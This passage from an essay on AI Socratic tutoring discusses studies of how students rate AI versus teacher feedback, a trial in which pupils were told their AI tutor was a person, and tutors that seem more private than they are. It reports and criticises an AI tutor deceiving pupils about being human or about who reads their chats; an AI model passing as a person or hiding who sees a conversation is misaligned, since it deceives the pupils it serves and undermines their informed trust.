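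Experiments with false labels suggest that some of this preference is unrelated to the content of the feedback. In *GenAI or Teacher?*, a conference paper from April 2026, 73 students rated comments from an AI and from a teacher about equally, but when the researchers revealed the sources, the AI's ratings fell and the teacher's rose. *Human-Labeled Feedback Signals More Investment* tested the same message under either label with 282 American college students, and its title is the main finding. However, the 173 students in *Quality counts?* recognised good feedback equally well under either label, though they trusted the provider less when they thought it was a language model.

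The distrust is the worry for an elenchus, because a student may stop listening to a provider she distrusts before she sees that her claims conflict. Vu and colleagues mention a 2009 study in which some students ignored praise from a supposed computer because they assumed it was programmed to praise everybody. A student could likewise dismiss a challenge by assuming that the tutor challenges everybody, as many Socratic tutors do.

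Some of the preference may be about quality. Vu and colleagues also describe a study of a Java programming course in which students did not know who had written their feedback. Those who received an instructor's comments improved their assignments more than those who received GPT-4's. Better models could reduce that difference, since it comes from the comments themselves, but not a difference that comes from how the feedback is labelled.

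### Seeming to be someone

If pupils work harder for a person, a company that reads these experiments may be tempted to give its tutor a first name, make it pause as if typing, and have it laugh. Vu and colleagues' students noticed such touches. When the "AI" wrote "haha", one of them thought, "I know you're not actually laughing". Eleven of the 27 questioned whether an AI could offer real care or connection, yet others said that its encouragement had helped them. So friendly language can be useful even from a tutor that everybody knows is a machine.

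Eedi had some defence for telling pupils in the LearnLM trial that their tutor was a person. A human tutor approved every message, so someone really was there, and if the pupils had known which tutor was which, the label could have affected the results. Telling pupils the same thing without a human tutor would be much worse. A thirteen-year-old who writes that she hates maths because her father shouts at her over homework thinks that somebody now knows this, and she would be wrong if only a chatbot had read it.

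In Morris and Maes's study, people who saw through the false label did worse than people who knew the truth from the start, which is a practical reason for honesty. Morris and Maes expect more pupils to believe such a label in schools, because pupils know their teachers. But they warn that a teacher who sends a model's comments under her own name still risks making her pupils doubt everything she writes.

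The moral objection would hold even if nobody ever found out. Socrates can ask Callicles to say only what he thinks because Socrates accepts the same rule himself. A tutor that passes for a person asks the student to be sincere while deceiving her about whom she is talking to. She may then give up a belief partly because she doesn't want to seem stubborn to someone who isn't there. One might reply that the belief was false and she is better off without it. The student who thinks that only hurtful lies are wrong would have to accept that reply, since a tutor that posed as a person to question her about harmless lies would itself be telling a harmless lie.

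Schools can use AI in tutoring and still keep a person in the conversation, without deceiving the pupil. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes Tutor CoPilot, which suggests three possible replies to a human tutor, who picks one, edits it or asks for more. In a trial with 1,000 elementary school pupils, tutors who used it were 10 percentage points more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking, and their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. A pupil who believes a person is asking her the question is right, even if a model drafted it. This costs more than a chatbot because the school still has to pay the tutors.

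A tutor can also mislead in the opposite direction, by seeming more private than it is. A student may tell a chatbot about the lie to her mother because she thinks nobody will know. But some schools' systems write summaries of these chats for teachers, and teachers who supervise AI practice are supposed to read the transcripts, so she may be telling her teacher without knowing it. If the school tells her this beforehand, she may keep the story to herself, and the candour that made the chatbot attractive will be lost. To keep that candour, the school must promise that no teacher will read the conversation, and honour the promise, but then no teacher will notice if the questioning goes wrong.
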